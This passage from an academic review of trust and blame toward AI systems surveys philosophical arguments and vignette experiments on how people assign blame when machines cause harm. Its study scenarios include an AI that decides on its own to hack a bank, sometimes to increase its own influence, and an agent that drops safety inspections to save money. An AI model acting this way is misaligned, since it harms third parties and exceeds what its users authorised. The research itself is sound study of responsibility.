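A theory of trust also has to explain betrayal. Viehoff suggests that trust really involves a milder feeling, the shock of a sudden reversal. A violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert feels more than disappointment, because she had treated the bow almost as part of herself. That sounds true, but her shock doesn't give her a grievance against the bow. The cyclist has a grievance against someone, or thinks he has, and a theory that leaves this out is to some extent no longer about trust.

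According to Philip Nickel's theory, we can trust a machine, but if it fails us, our grievance is against people. A doctor who lets a diagnostic system settle some question trusts the system itself, because she gives it discretion and expects it to do its job. If it fails, its designers are to blame. Viehoff objects that if the designers betrayed her, she was trusting them rather than the system.

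*Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, also tries to allow for trust in AI while basing trust on moral responsibility. It treats an AI system as a "socio-technical tool", whose trustworthiness depends partly on what it can do and partly on how the people behind it represent what it can do. If the agent's maker sold it as safe for maintenance calendars without testing it on one, the firm's trust in the agent would be misplaced because of what the maker had said. Viehoff's objection to Nickel seems to apply here, but it is probably not a serious problem for the thesis. Anyone who trusts a machine on these terms has to ask who is vouching for it, as Ryan wanted.

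### Responding to trust

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, had already responded to several arguments for trusting machines. One is that some people feel trust towards AI. Another is that people also trust animals and institutions, which aren't human. A third is that human trust may be the wrong standard for a relationship with a machine.

Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that the purpose of trust is to help people overcome their vulnerability to each other, and that it can do this because the trusted party responds to it. If you tell a colleague that you are counting on her, she has one more reason to turn up. Animals and institutions could respond in a similar way, but narrow AI systems can't. Al concludes that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and answer for it.

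Viehoff replies that people also need to manage their dependence on things, and that Nguyen's kind of trust helps them do so. Al's claim about AI may also be out of date. A rope doesn't respond to being told that you are counting on it, but an agent built on a language model might. A supervisor who wrote "I'm relying on you to keep every safety check" could well get different behaviour. Al could say that the agent was responding to an instruction, not to her trust. Whether he is right depends on whether anything matters to the agent, a question Ryan thought he had settled.

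### Is the dispute about a word?

Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would serve people best. He thinks either would do if everyone knew which one they were using. But Ryan and Al worry that people who say they trust machines also carry over the moral associations of trust between people, which companies could exploit.

Viehoff accepts the risk but thinks it may be worth taking, because if people can't trust machines they can't distrust them either. They could only decline to rely on a machine, which is difficult when a large company has more or less forced it on them. Distrust would let them stay wary and even angry, and might push designers to do better.

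But people can distrust the company instead, and Ryan would encourage them to. That seems enough if the company is careless or dishonest. It works less well when an honest developer doesn't know what its own model will do, because users then need to watch the model closely without thinking badly of anyone. Nguyen would call this distrust of the model and Ryan would presumably call it cautious reliance, but they would be recommending the same behaviour.

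Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the dispute and sees no end to it. He thinks both sides have been too quick to define trust as reliance plus an extra factor, because every proposed factor has counterexamples even among people. A child trusts a parent without calculating anything, and professionals may trust each other's competence with little thought of good will. He argues that without an agreed theory of trust between people, nobody can simply apply one to machines to show that people can or can't trust AI.

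Ferrario proposes that trust is a property of reliance, and that it rises as people spend less effort on monitoring. He imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but only after reading its documentation, interrupting colleagues for second opinions and having an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort, so although they all rely on the system, they trust it more than Bob does. Trust also depends on confidence, so Bob's trust could grow even if hospital rules required him to keep checking.

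By this measure the supervisor trusted the van agent a great deal, since she did not monitor it at all. Ferrario can still criticise her, because he separately requires reliance to be based on what a system can do, and she had not found that out. His theory is useful for deciding how closely to watch a machine, and it makes trust easier to measure in experiments. But it leaves out betrayal, so it is little help in working out whether anyone let the cyclist down.

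### What blaming a machine could achieve

There is a similar dispute about blame. Altehenger and Menges, who have also defended the blameworthiness of machines with the example of the ruthless taxi, mostly set that question aside in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) and ask what blaming a machine could accomplish. They conclude that there is some reason to blame machines, though other reasons may outweigh it.

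They don't expect blame to give a machine what it deserves. They doubt that it is good for the guilty to suffer, and blame doesn't seem to hurt an AI system anyway. Blame could improve a system's behaviour if engineers built it to treat blame as feedback. A well-designed system might even respond to blame better than people do, because it wouldn't try to shift the blame to someone else.

Other uses of blame don't require the machine to understand anything. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest and stand up for their own safety. They can also signal which norms they hold, much as someone does by objecting to a colleague's racist joke. And they can start a conversation with each other about how cars ought to behave, even if the car takes no part in it. Similarly,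 condemning long-dead American slaveholders and German Nazis helps the living think about right and wrong.

The comparison with the dead shows that blame can be worthwhile when its target can't hear it, but not that it can be worthwhile when its target isn't blameworthy. The slaveholders were blameworthy, and that is much of the reason for condemning them. Altehenger and Menges can reply that the car's priorities are objectionable whether or not the car is to blame for them. The same is true of an unjust law, but people who protest against a law usually direct their demands at legislators.

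Altehenger and Menges also argue that blame helps people manage their relationships, drawing on T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to revise one's relationship with them in light of what they did. If Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, grew careless about the staff plan, his employer might give the job to somebody else. Suppose an AI system drew up the plan instead, and began to neglect it in order to search the internet for deals. The household would stop relying on the system and order a new one. That is sensible, but it need not involve blame, since people also replace leaking kettles without blaming them. Unlike a kettle, the system had priorities, but the household could replace it because they were the wrong ones and still think of this as changing suppliers.

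### Whether blame is unfitting

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that anger at AI systems is unfitting, whichever sense of responsibility is meant. AI systems don't care about anything, so their actions reveal no character. They can supply technical explanations but not judgments, and they can't show anyone too little regard because they can't weigh other people's interests. When Tollon's phone fails just as he is about to buy running shoes, he is angry because it has frustrated his goal. Anger at a wrongdoer also involves an urge to retaliate, and he thinks it would be absurd to take revenge on a phone. He recommends taking Strawson's objective attitude towards AI instead. Some philosophers go further and hold that blaming a robot is morally wrong as well as irrational.

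Tollon's claim about character is the most doubtful of these, because an AI agent may have goals that explain what it does. But even if all his claims are right, unfitting blame could be useful. Tollon says that adults punish small children who don't really deserve it because it helps them to develop, and he counts this as part of the objective attitude. This may also be the best way to understand Altehenger and Menges's proposal. People could criticise a machine to retrain it, or to stand by its victims, without resenting it.

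Altehenger and Menges point out that blaming the innocent is usually unfair because blame hurts them. If blame can't hurt a machine, this objection to blaming it doesn't apply. That seems right as far as the machine is concerned, but blaming it may also affect other people.

### The scapegoating objection

Blaming the machine may draw attention away from a designer or company that deserves the blame. Altehenger and Menges accept that this worry is valid and may sometimes outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine, but they reply that sometimes no person is to blame. They add that people may need to respond on the spot, when the culprit isn't there. For example, if a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander can show solidarity with the other customers by rebuking the robot.

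The reply that nobody else may be to blame is weak in practice, because people rarely know this at the time. In the depot version of the van crash, it would take a long inquiry to establish that the firm and the agent's maker had both been careful. If everyone had blamed the agent in the first week, the inquiry might not have happened. The waiter case is more persuasive, but the bystander could also tell the customers that the restaurant should be ashamed of itself.

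Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, take the objection more seriously but still see a use for blame. They hold that AI systems can't be responsible because they lack the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. They also think a company that treats an algorithm as the decision-maker shields the people who designed and deployed it. But they propose that institutions treat the public's blame as a diagnostic signal of where a system of people and machines has failed, rather than dismiss it as irrational. They sort this blame into three types.

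| Type of blame | What people say | What it suggests | Where it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is too opaque | Designers and developers, who should have made it easier to understand and safer |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over decisions that people should make | The institution that deployed it and relied on it too heavily |
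| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The outcome broke a moral or safety norm | Potentially everyone involved in design, training and deployment, and the norms that govern the system's use |

After the van crash, the mechanics might complain that nobody can tell why the agent drops things from the calendar. That is blame from ignorance, and it should lead investigators to the agent's maker. The supervisor might say that she didn't have time to stop it, which points to the firm. The cyclist's complaint that the agent risked his life to save money is condemnation, and it should lead investigators to the firm's instruction and perhaps to the agent's training.

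Killoran and Park draw the types from earlier research, but their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether the types lead investigators to the right people. Blame can also mislead them. A supervisor who had plenty of time but didn't bother to read the list would also say that she couldn't have stopped it. A developer could reduce complaints about opacity by having the agent give smoother explanations, whether or not they were true. And harms that nobody notices produce no blame, so a quiet error in a welfare system might draw none for years. An investigator should treat blame as a lead to check, like a witness statement.

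### Who is doing the blaming

Whether blaming a machine shields people probably depends on who does the blaming. When the cyclist says that the agent nearly killed him, the obvious next question is who put it in charge of brakes. When the firm announces that "the AI made an error", it invites everyone to ask no further questions. The firm loses almost nothing by saying this, and it can't be protesting, since it chose the agent and told it what to save. The same goes for trust. A driver who says that she trusts the agent is describing her own attitude, but a company that advertises "AI you can trust" is asking customers for an attitude that will make them check less.

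The uses of blame also differ in how easily they shield people from responsibility. Conversation is probably the safest, because people who discuss why the car ignored pedestrians will sooner or later ask who set its priorities. Signalling is riskier, since a bystander who has rebuked the robot waiter may feel the matter is closed. Replacing the machine may be the riskiest, because it looks like a remedy even if nothing else has changed.

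Institutions can reduce the danger by sending every complaint about a machine to a named person who must answer it. Killoran and Park note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can seldom trace a failure completely, but people are still responsible for the decisions they made. A hospital could open a case when a patient complains that "the computer ignored me", and require a manager to explain what happened and what will change. Patients could then blame the computer without excusing the manager. Most people who blame machines, however, have no such procedure available to them. Philosophical argument can't establish whether blaming a machine leaves them with less blame for the people who built and deployed it. If it does, even a victim's justified protest could help those people escape blame.

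## Experiments on whom people blame when a machine does harm

Psychologists have tested whether blaming a machine leads people to blame the humans involved less. They have mostly used vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and rate how much blame each party in it deserves.

The five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, all use the same story. Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" and says nothing about crime. The AI weighs several options, decides that hacking is the best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

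In the first study, 50 people rated Henry and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. On average they gave the AI 78 for blame and Henry 45. They also rated the AI higher for causing the loss (80 against 42) and for being able to foresee it (68 against 38). Henry's average blame rating may be misleading, because the standard deviation was 35. Participants disagreed widely about him, and perhaps few thought he deserved a medium amount of blame.

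Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Intent or foresight came up in 26 per cent of the explanations, autonomy in 20 per cent and a broken norm in 18 per cent. The AI in this story acted on purpose, on its own initiative and against the law, so any of these could explain its high rating.

### Who chose the hack

About 160 people took part in the second study, and each read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Henry tells the AI to break into the bank. The second keeps the original plot, in which the AI picks the method. In the third, Henry only tells the AI that he hopes to raise money for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank unasked.

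When Henry ordered the hack, his blame rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the AI chose the method, Henry's rating was 50 and the AI's was 74. The ratings were almost the same when the AI chose the goal as well (49 and 73).

Carro and Lagnado explain the first difference by autonomy. In an earlier experiment with two humans, participants generally saw the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who ordered it. Here they saw Henry as more of a cause than the AI that obeyed him, presumably because an AI seems less free to refuse. But autonomy alone doesn't explain why the AI that chose its own goal drew no more blame than the one that chose only the method. Henry's score of 49 for talking about his plans is also odd. Some participants may have wanted a human to share the blame, or may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

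For the third study, another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped. The AI now wants money for a political campaign of its own. It either tells Henry to hack the bank or tells him to make money quickly and leaves the method to him, and Henry does the hacking. Setting these ratings beside those from the second study shows how much blame a human and an AI drew for the same conduct:

| Conduct | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
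|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on instruction | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money quickly | 50 | 26 |
| Decided alone to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every row, by 20 to 40 points. The AI's rating was high in the original story because the AI had done the worst thing in it, and a man who did the same was rated 94. So the high rating doesn't mean that people are especially hard on machines.

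The two ratings in each row come from groups that the researchers recruited separately, which weakens the comparison. Participants averaged 38 years old in the second study and 45 in the third. An AI with political ambitions is also a strange character, and some participants may have thought that anyone who took orders from it deserved what he got.

According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found that people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

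### Who broke a norm

Earlier experiments seem to contradict each other about whether people blame machines more or less than they blame humans. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In 2021 Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation when each made the same decision in a story about agriculture.

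Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that whom people blame can depend on who else made a mistake. In each of their stories, a pedestrian dies, and the car has a main driver and a second driver who can take over. Either driver may be a human or a machine.

In some of the stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Among 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points on a 100-point scale. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference.

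In other cases, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both are at fault. In these cases, the human's rating was 17 points higher than the machine's. A machine as main driver was rated 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine. It behaved identically both times, so the presence of a careless human seems to have made people judge the machine less harshly.

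A second study with 382 people found the same 17-point difference. Later studies found smaller differences, of 11 points among 375 people and 3 points among 2,000. The direction of the difference therefore looks more reliable than its size. Awad and colleagues also averaged blame with causal responsibility, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it. The leniency they report towards machines may partly be leniency towards manufacturers.

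*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, in which a human and a machine each acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed one, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

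These results conflict less than they appear to, because people mainly blame whoever broke a norm. That explains the bank hack, Meier and colleagues' results and the car crashes with a single mistake, and it may also explain the results for Malle's robot. The subtitle of Malle's paper proposes that people apply different norms to humans and robots. If people expect a robot to save the greater number, a robot that refuses breaks a norm that a human making the same choice does not.

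The findings still conflict on whether people judge humans and machines equally when they break the same norm. Meier and colleagues' machines acted independently, while Awad and colleagues' shared a car with a human who was supposed to drive or keep watch, so participants may have seen those cars as partly under human control. But the hacking AI that was rated 74 acted on its own initiative, and a man who did the same was still rated 20 points higher. Meier and colleagues also failed to detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that there isn't one, so their conclusion about equal standards may be too strong.

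### The people behind the machine

The fourth study of the bank hack added the AI's developer. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer's own security tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave Henry a blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the version where the AI chooses the method, the developer had skimped on tests that might have predicted the failure, and Henry had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and Henry 36.

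Henry's blame had been 50 in the same situation without a developer. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces the blame on the other human but not on the machine. The drop is striking because Henry behaved worse this time, by leaving the AI unsupervised. But it only just reached statistical significance, and a direct test did not find that Henry's blame had fallen by more than the AI's, which went from 74 to 68. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

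They also take their results to count against the responsibility gap, since participants went on blaming humans. But Matthias claimed that nobody would deserve the blame, and people can be blamed without deserving it. The developer in these stories was also reckless or careless, so Matthias could have blamed it too. A better test would use a story like the depot version of the van crash, where everyone took proper care. If participants still gave the developer 82, that would support Danaher's worry that people look for someone to blame even when nobody deserves it.

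Supervising a machine seems to reduce the blame a person receives. Shank, DeSanti and Timothy Maninger described four real incidents and varied who had made the decision. People faulted a human who was monitoring an AI less than a human who decided alone or one who acted on an AI's recommendation. But they faulted the AI about equally in every arrangement, so the blame the monitor avoided did not shift to the AI, and part of it may have disappeared.

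In both joint arrangements, participants still blamed the AI less than the human. If these results applied to the original van case, people would blame the supervisor more than the agent, but less than a human planner who had cancelled the inspection acting alone.

The fifth study of the bank hack split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Henry asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the language model 70 and Henry 28. The tool got the most blame even though the language model had told it to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this was because the tool was closer to the harm, much as a human who carries out a plan tends to be seen as more of a cause than the human who ordered it.

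Henry's drop from 50 to 28 is larger than the one the developer produced, even though his conduct was the same and participants had only read a more detailed description of the machine. A company might therefore be able to make its customers seem less to blame by describing its product as a team of components, though nobody has tested whether this would also help the company.

### Perceived mind

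People also blame machines more when the machines seem to have minds. In an early sign of this, Hinds and her colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one when a task went wrong. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked whether people then blame anyone else less.

Joo's first study used five stories that resemble real incidents, including a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas and a vaccine program that put high-status staff first. Each of the 180 participants read three of the stories and divided responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer got 40 per cent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

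That is only a correlation, so in the second study Joo gave the AI a personality for some participants. They read that Tay, the program that decides who gets vaccinated first, is a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog, likes hiking and coffee, and loves *Star Wars*. Other participants read about the same program without the biography. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

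The AI's rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0 with the biography, and no other party's rating fell. The programmer's and the company's ratings were also slightly higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The third study went back to asking participants to divide up 100 per cent of the responsibility. In the scenario, an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of the 101 participants also read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Tony got 10 per cent of the responsibility, compared with 6 per cent for the nameless version, and the company's share fell from 29 to 23 per cent. Both changes were only just significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and neither would have been significant on the usual two-tailed test.

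Joo's manipulation also helps to show why ratings can't establish that a machine is responsible. People blamed Tay more, even though Tay had only hobbies, a dog and a few personal details. Situational awareness may matter to whether Tony is responsible, but a fondness for the guitar surely doesn't. Killoran and Park treat public blame as a clue to where a system failed, but anyone using it that way would have to allow for how the company had named and marketed the system.

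### Whether blame is a fixed sum

In Joo's studies, participants assigned less blame to the company only when they had to divide a fixed total. In that format, a larger share for the AI must reduce another party's share, even if the participant is no less angry with that party. But the fixed total doesn't determine whose share shrinks. In the third study, the company's share fell by more than the AI's rose, and the programmer's share rose slightly.

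Joo took the format from earlier research, including *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, by Ryan McManus and colleagues. It suits some questions, such as how three companies should split the cost of a crash, where more for one means less for the others. But resentment has no fixed total, so the cyclist can be furious with the firm without being any less furious with the agent's maker.

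People who rate each party separately don't treat blame as a fixed sum either. In the first study of the bank hack, the AI and Henry got a total of 123 points of blame. When the AI consisted of two parts, those parts and Henry got a total of 177.

But separate ratings aren't always independent. Participants blamed Henry less when the developer appeared, and less again when the AI became two components, although nobody had asked them to divide the blame. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. People may judge each party partly by comparison with the worst one in the story.

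These experiments give limited support to the scapegoating worry from the previous section. A machine sometimes draws blame away from people. In Joo's experiments, however, the company got more than twice the AI's share of the blame even when the AI was Tony, and the effect disappeared when participants could blame everyone as much as they liked. Joo recommends caution for the same reason. The strongest evidence that people escape blame concerns Henry, an ordinary user, and the monitors in Shank and DeSanti's study, not the powerful companies that critics usually have in mind.

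### Credit for a tool

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested how little a machine has to do before people hold it responsible. Their AI's only role is to warn a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility that another car, which has priority, is coming from the right. The warning is either spoken or a vibration in the steering wheel.

In the main study, 746 people each read a version of the story, with the assistant on or off and with or without a crash. They then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100. In the crash stories, switching the assistant on raised its rating by 47 points and lowered the driver's by 28. When the driver avoided the crash, switching it on raised its rating by 137 points and lowered the driver's by 43, which left the two roughly equal. Whether the assistant spoke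 or vibrated made no difference.

The same participants strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. Longin and colleagues call this a dissonance between what people believe about AI assistants and how they treat them. They then ran a second crash study with 194 people, in which the warning system did not use AI. The system's rating was no higher when it was switched on, so they conclude that responsibility is shared only when AI is involved.

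The evidence is stronger for credit than for blame. In the crash stories, the AI assistant's rating when it was off was 143 points below the driver's. The scale stops at 100, so the assistant's rating was at most −43. Turning it on added 47 points, which brings the rating to about 4 at most. So on average, participants did not really agree that the assistant was responsible for the crash, but they disagreed less than when it was off.

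The comparison with the plain warning system is also less clear than it looks. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when that system was on and by 28 points with the AI. The 17-point drop was not significant in the statistical model, but the difference between the two drops is small, and the participants came from separate experiments.

Calling something a tool and giving it credit may not be contradictory. A climber might say that her rope saved her life. But praising the rope would be stranger, and the participants' ratings of praise showed the same pattern, so some of them probably saw the assistant as more than an ordinary tool.

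Longin and colleagues offer two explanations for why the assistant got more credit than blame. One is that people treat human advisers the same way. The other comes from Stuart and Kneer, who unexpectedly found that people blamed an AI less when its decision did harm than when it did none. They suggest that harm makes people stricter about what can count as a moral agent. If they are right, people may not ask whether a machine that takes a reckless risk can really be blamed until somebody has been hurt.

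### What people mean by "responsible"

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds of responsibility. They used records of real defendants in Florida and the defendants' scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In one study of 200 people, a judge followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge on whether to grant bail. In a second, with 194 people, the program or a human judge made the decision alone. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

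| Kind of responsibility | What the statement claimed | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Task, authority, power and obligation | Protecting the defendant's rights, for example, was its job, or it had the skills to do so | Lower |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Slightly lower as an adviser, similar as a decision-maker |
| Cause, blame and liability | It led to the outcome, deserved blame or should compensate those harmed | Similar |
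| Praise | It deserved praise for a good outcome | Similar as an adviser, lower as a decision-maker |

Participants thus thought that getting bail decisions right was less the program's job than a human's, but they blamed the program about as much as a human when decisions went wrong. The similarity mostly reflects their reluctance to blame either, since blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all for both humans and machines.

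Participants agreed most with the statement that the decision-maker or adviser should justify itself. This doesn't by itself show that they considered machines morally responsible, even on Smith's view that being morally responsible means being open to such a demand, because the statement doesn't distinguish between answering for a decision and displaying the reasons for it. A participant might agree because a defendant in jail deserves an explanation, but think that the court owes it and the program should merely print it out.

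Lima and colleagues had a similar problem with liability. A program owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone. Participants who agreed that it should may have meant that its owner should pay, or that someone should compensate the victims.

Ratings on a single slider marked "blame" are even harder to interpret. Participants seem to separate blame from causation to some extent. They gave the AI that obeyed Henry's order 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame, while Henry got 82 for causation and 87 for blame. But it is unclear whether the 47 reflects resentment (moral accountability), a judgment that the AI had bad priorities (attributability), or just a feeling that something was wrong with it (no moral responsibility at all).

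Joo deliberately measured blame as a judgment rather than a feeling. The results hint that the judgment can change without the feeling, because the biography that made Tay seem more at fault did not make people like or trust him any less. We normally like a person less when we come to see them as more at fault. If people don't respond to machines in this way, they may be blaming them in a sense very different from Strawson's.

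### From a questionnaire to a real case

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and people may judge quite differently when some of the blame would otherwise fall on them. Most of the studies recruited people online, and some of the samples were unrepresentative. Lima and colleagues' participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public.

The stories also give participants facts that a real inquiry would take months to establish. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had decided on the hack by itself and that the developer had not tested it properly. A bank customer who had just lost her savings would know neither fact, and she might hear the developer's account first. If the developer said the AI had acted on its own, her ratings might resemble those for the version without a developer, where participants could blame only Henry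 and the AI.

Researchers could test this by giving participants the company's statement first and the rest of the facts later. Besides collecting ratings, they could record whom participants chose to complain to or whether they asked to see the test results. A person might give the AI 78 for blame and still sue the developer, because the AI has no money.

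## Experiments on people who share work with a machine

How responsible the van supervisor thinks she is for the crash could affect how carefully she reads the next list. Researchers have put participants in similar positions. Some asked participants how responsible they felt after working with a machine, and others watched whether participants behaved worse when a machine could do part of the job.

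### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee an autonomous delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The right action was always available until the last flight, when every action led to a crash.

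Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash. Those who had only one option agreed less than each of the other groups, which did not differ from one another. Estimated from the test statistics, the number of options explains roughly 35 per cent of the variation in these ratings, but only about 3 per cent of the variation in responsibility ratings for the AI. Ratings for the AI differed only between the groups with one option and six, and ratings for the developer did not differ at all. The paper's abstract simplifies this to no change for either. It seems that little of the responsibility participants disclaimed shifted to the AI or the developer, much as the blame that Shank and DeSanti's monitors avoided did not shift to the AI.

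People with one option also felt that they had less of a role in causing the crash and understood it less, which fits the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. They could refuse the option but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Under Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, they would presumably have only a small share of the responsibility for what the drone did.

But nobody could have prevented the last crash. Participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one because they seemed to have a choice. They had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights, which may have made them more willing to accept blame for the last crash. Faas and colleagues count the answers as judgments of moral responsibility, but a participant could read the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" as a remark about causes.

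One extra option was enough to restore the sense of responsibility, although people with two options chose no more accurately than people with six. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. The van firm could put an "approve" button next to an alternative that no sensible person would pick, and the supervisor might then feel responsible for a decision the software had already made.

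### A machine instead of a colleague

Working with an AI can also make people take more responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 participants. In the stories they used, a team of two processes loan applications at a bank. One member is human, and the other is either an AI system or a second employee. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

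In the first study, participants who imagined being on the team gave themselves 48 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague, a small difference (0.24 standard deviations). In two later studies the difference was about 10 points, or roughly half a standard deviation. Participants who judged somebody else on the team also gave that person 9 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI (0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations).

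Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. In their account, people see the AI as bound by its instructions and its place in the team, and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled something. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which having an AI partner raised the human's responsibility. Neither how threatened people felt by the AI nor how much of a mind they saw in it explained the effect.

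The evidence for this mechanism is weaker for people judging themselves, because the second study asked only about a stranger called "Employee 1". Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have adjusted the second answer to suit the first. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of the four studies, all of which used imagined bank errors.

None of the four experiments included people working alone. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) did, and it paid players real money. A player could choose €10 each for themselves and a recipient, or take €12 and leave the recipient €2. Some players decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second player or with a computer that reproduced the choices of earlier players, and in these versions the selfish option went ahead only if both deciders chose it. About 60 people made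 the decision in each version.

People who decided alone rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who shared the decision with another human. People who shared it with a computer gave ratings about 2 points lower than people who shared it with a human, a difference that could easily be chance.

So working with a partner, human or machine, seems to make people feel less responsible than working alone. It is less clear that a colleague reduces this feeling more than an AI does. Kirchkamp and Strobel's players rated their own responsibility separately. The bank participants, like those in two of Joo's studies, had to divide a fixed total, so any doubt that a machine can be responsible raised the human's share. The settings also differ in that the players answered before they knew the outcome and their computer was much simpler than a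 modern AI system. Still, it would be worth repeating the bank studies with separate ratings.

### Excuses for oneself

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) seems to contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, because it found that people use an AI to excuse themselves. In the clearest of its three studies, 587 participants imagined that they, or somebody called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger. That person first asked Delphi, an AI system that gives moral advice, about keeping $8.

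When Delphi called the $8 split ethical and the person went ahead with it, participants rated themselves −12 and Riley −21, on a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50. When Delphi called the split unethical and the person did it anyway, participants were harder on themselves (−18) than on Riley (−13). People accepted the AI's approval as an excuse more readily for themselves than for Riley. They also seem to have found their own selfishness harder to justify when the AI had disapproved.

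According to the paper's subtitle, people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. This claim goes beyond what Dong and Bocian measured, because they never asked how responsible the AI was. In the Delphi study, they assumed that people could shift responsibility to the AI when it had agreed with the choice. In an earlier study, participants rated the agency of a self-driving Tesla, including how well it could "feel what is happening around it". They rated the car 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning it and 3.5 when they imagined somebody else owning it. But a car that senses its surroundings well isn't obviously more to blame for hitting a pedestrian.

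These studies also had no human adviser, so a friend's approval might have had the same effect. That seems likely, because *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that when outsiders judged a biased decision-maker, advice from an AI lowered that person's perceived responsibility about as much as advice from a human did.

The contradiction with the bank studies mostly disappears once we look at what each team compared. Dong and Bocian compared people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. The fourth bank study happens to include both comparisons. It gave these average shares of responsibility to the person judged, who was either the participant or a stranger called Jo:

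| Person judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 56 | 45 |
| Jo | 64 | 55 |

Participants rated themselves 8 to 10 points less responsible than Jo, whether the partner was an AI or a colleague. They also held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, whether that human was Jo or themselves, so both effects can be real. The bank employee gained nothing from the mistake, whereas the person who consulted Delphi kept an extra $3, so participants in the Delphi study probably had more reason to look for an excuse.

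### Paying to share the decision

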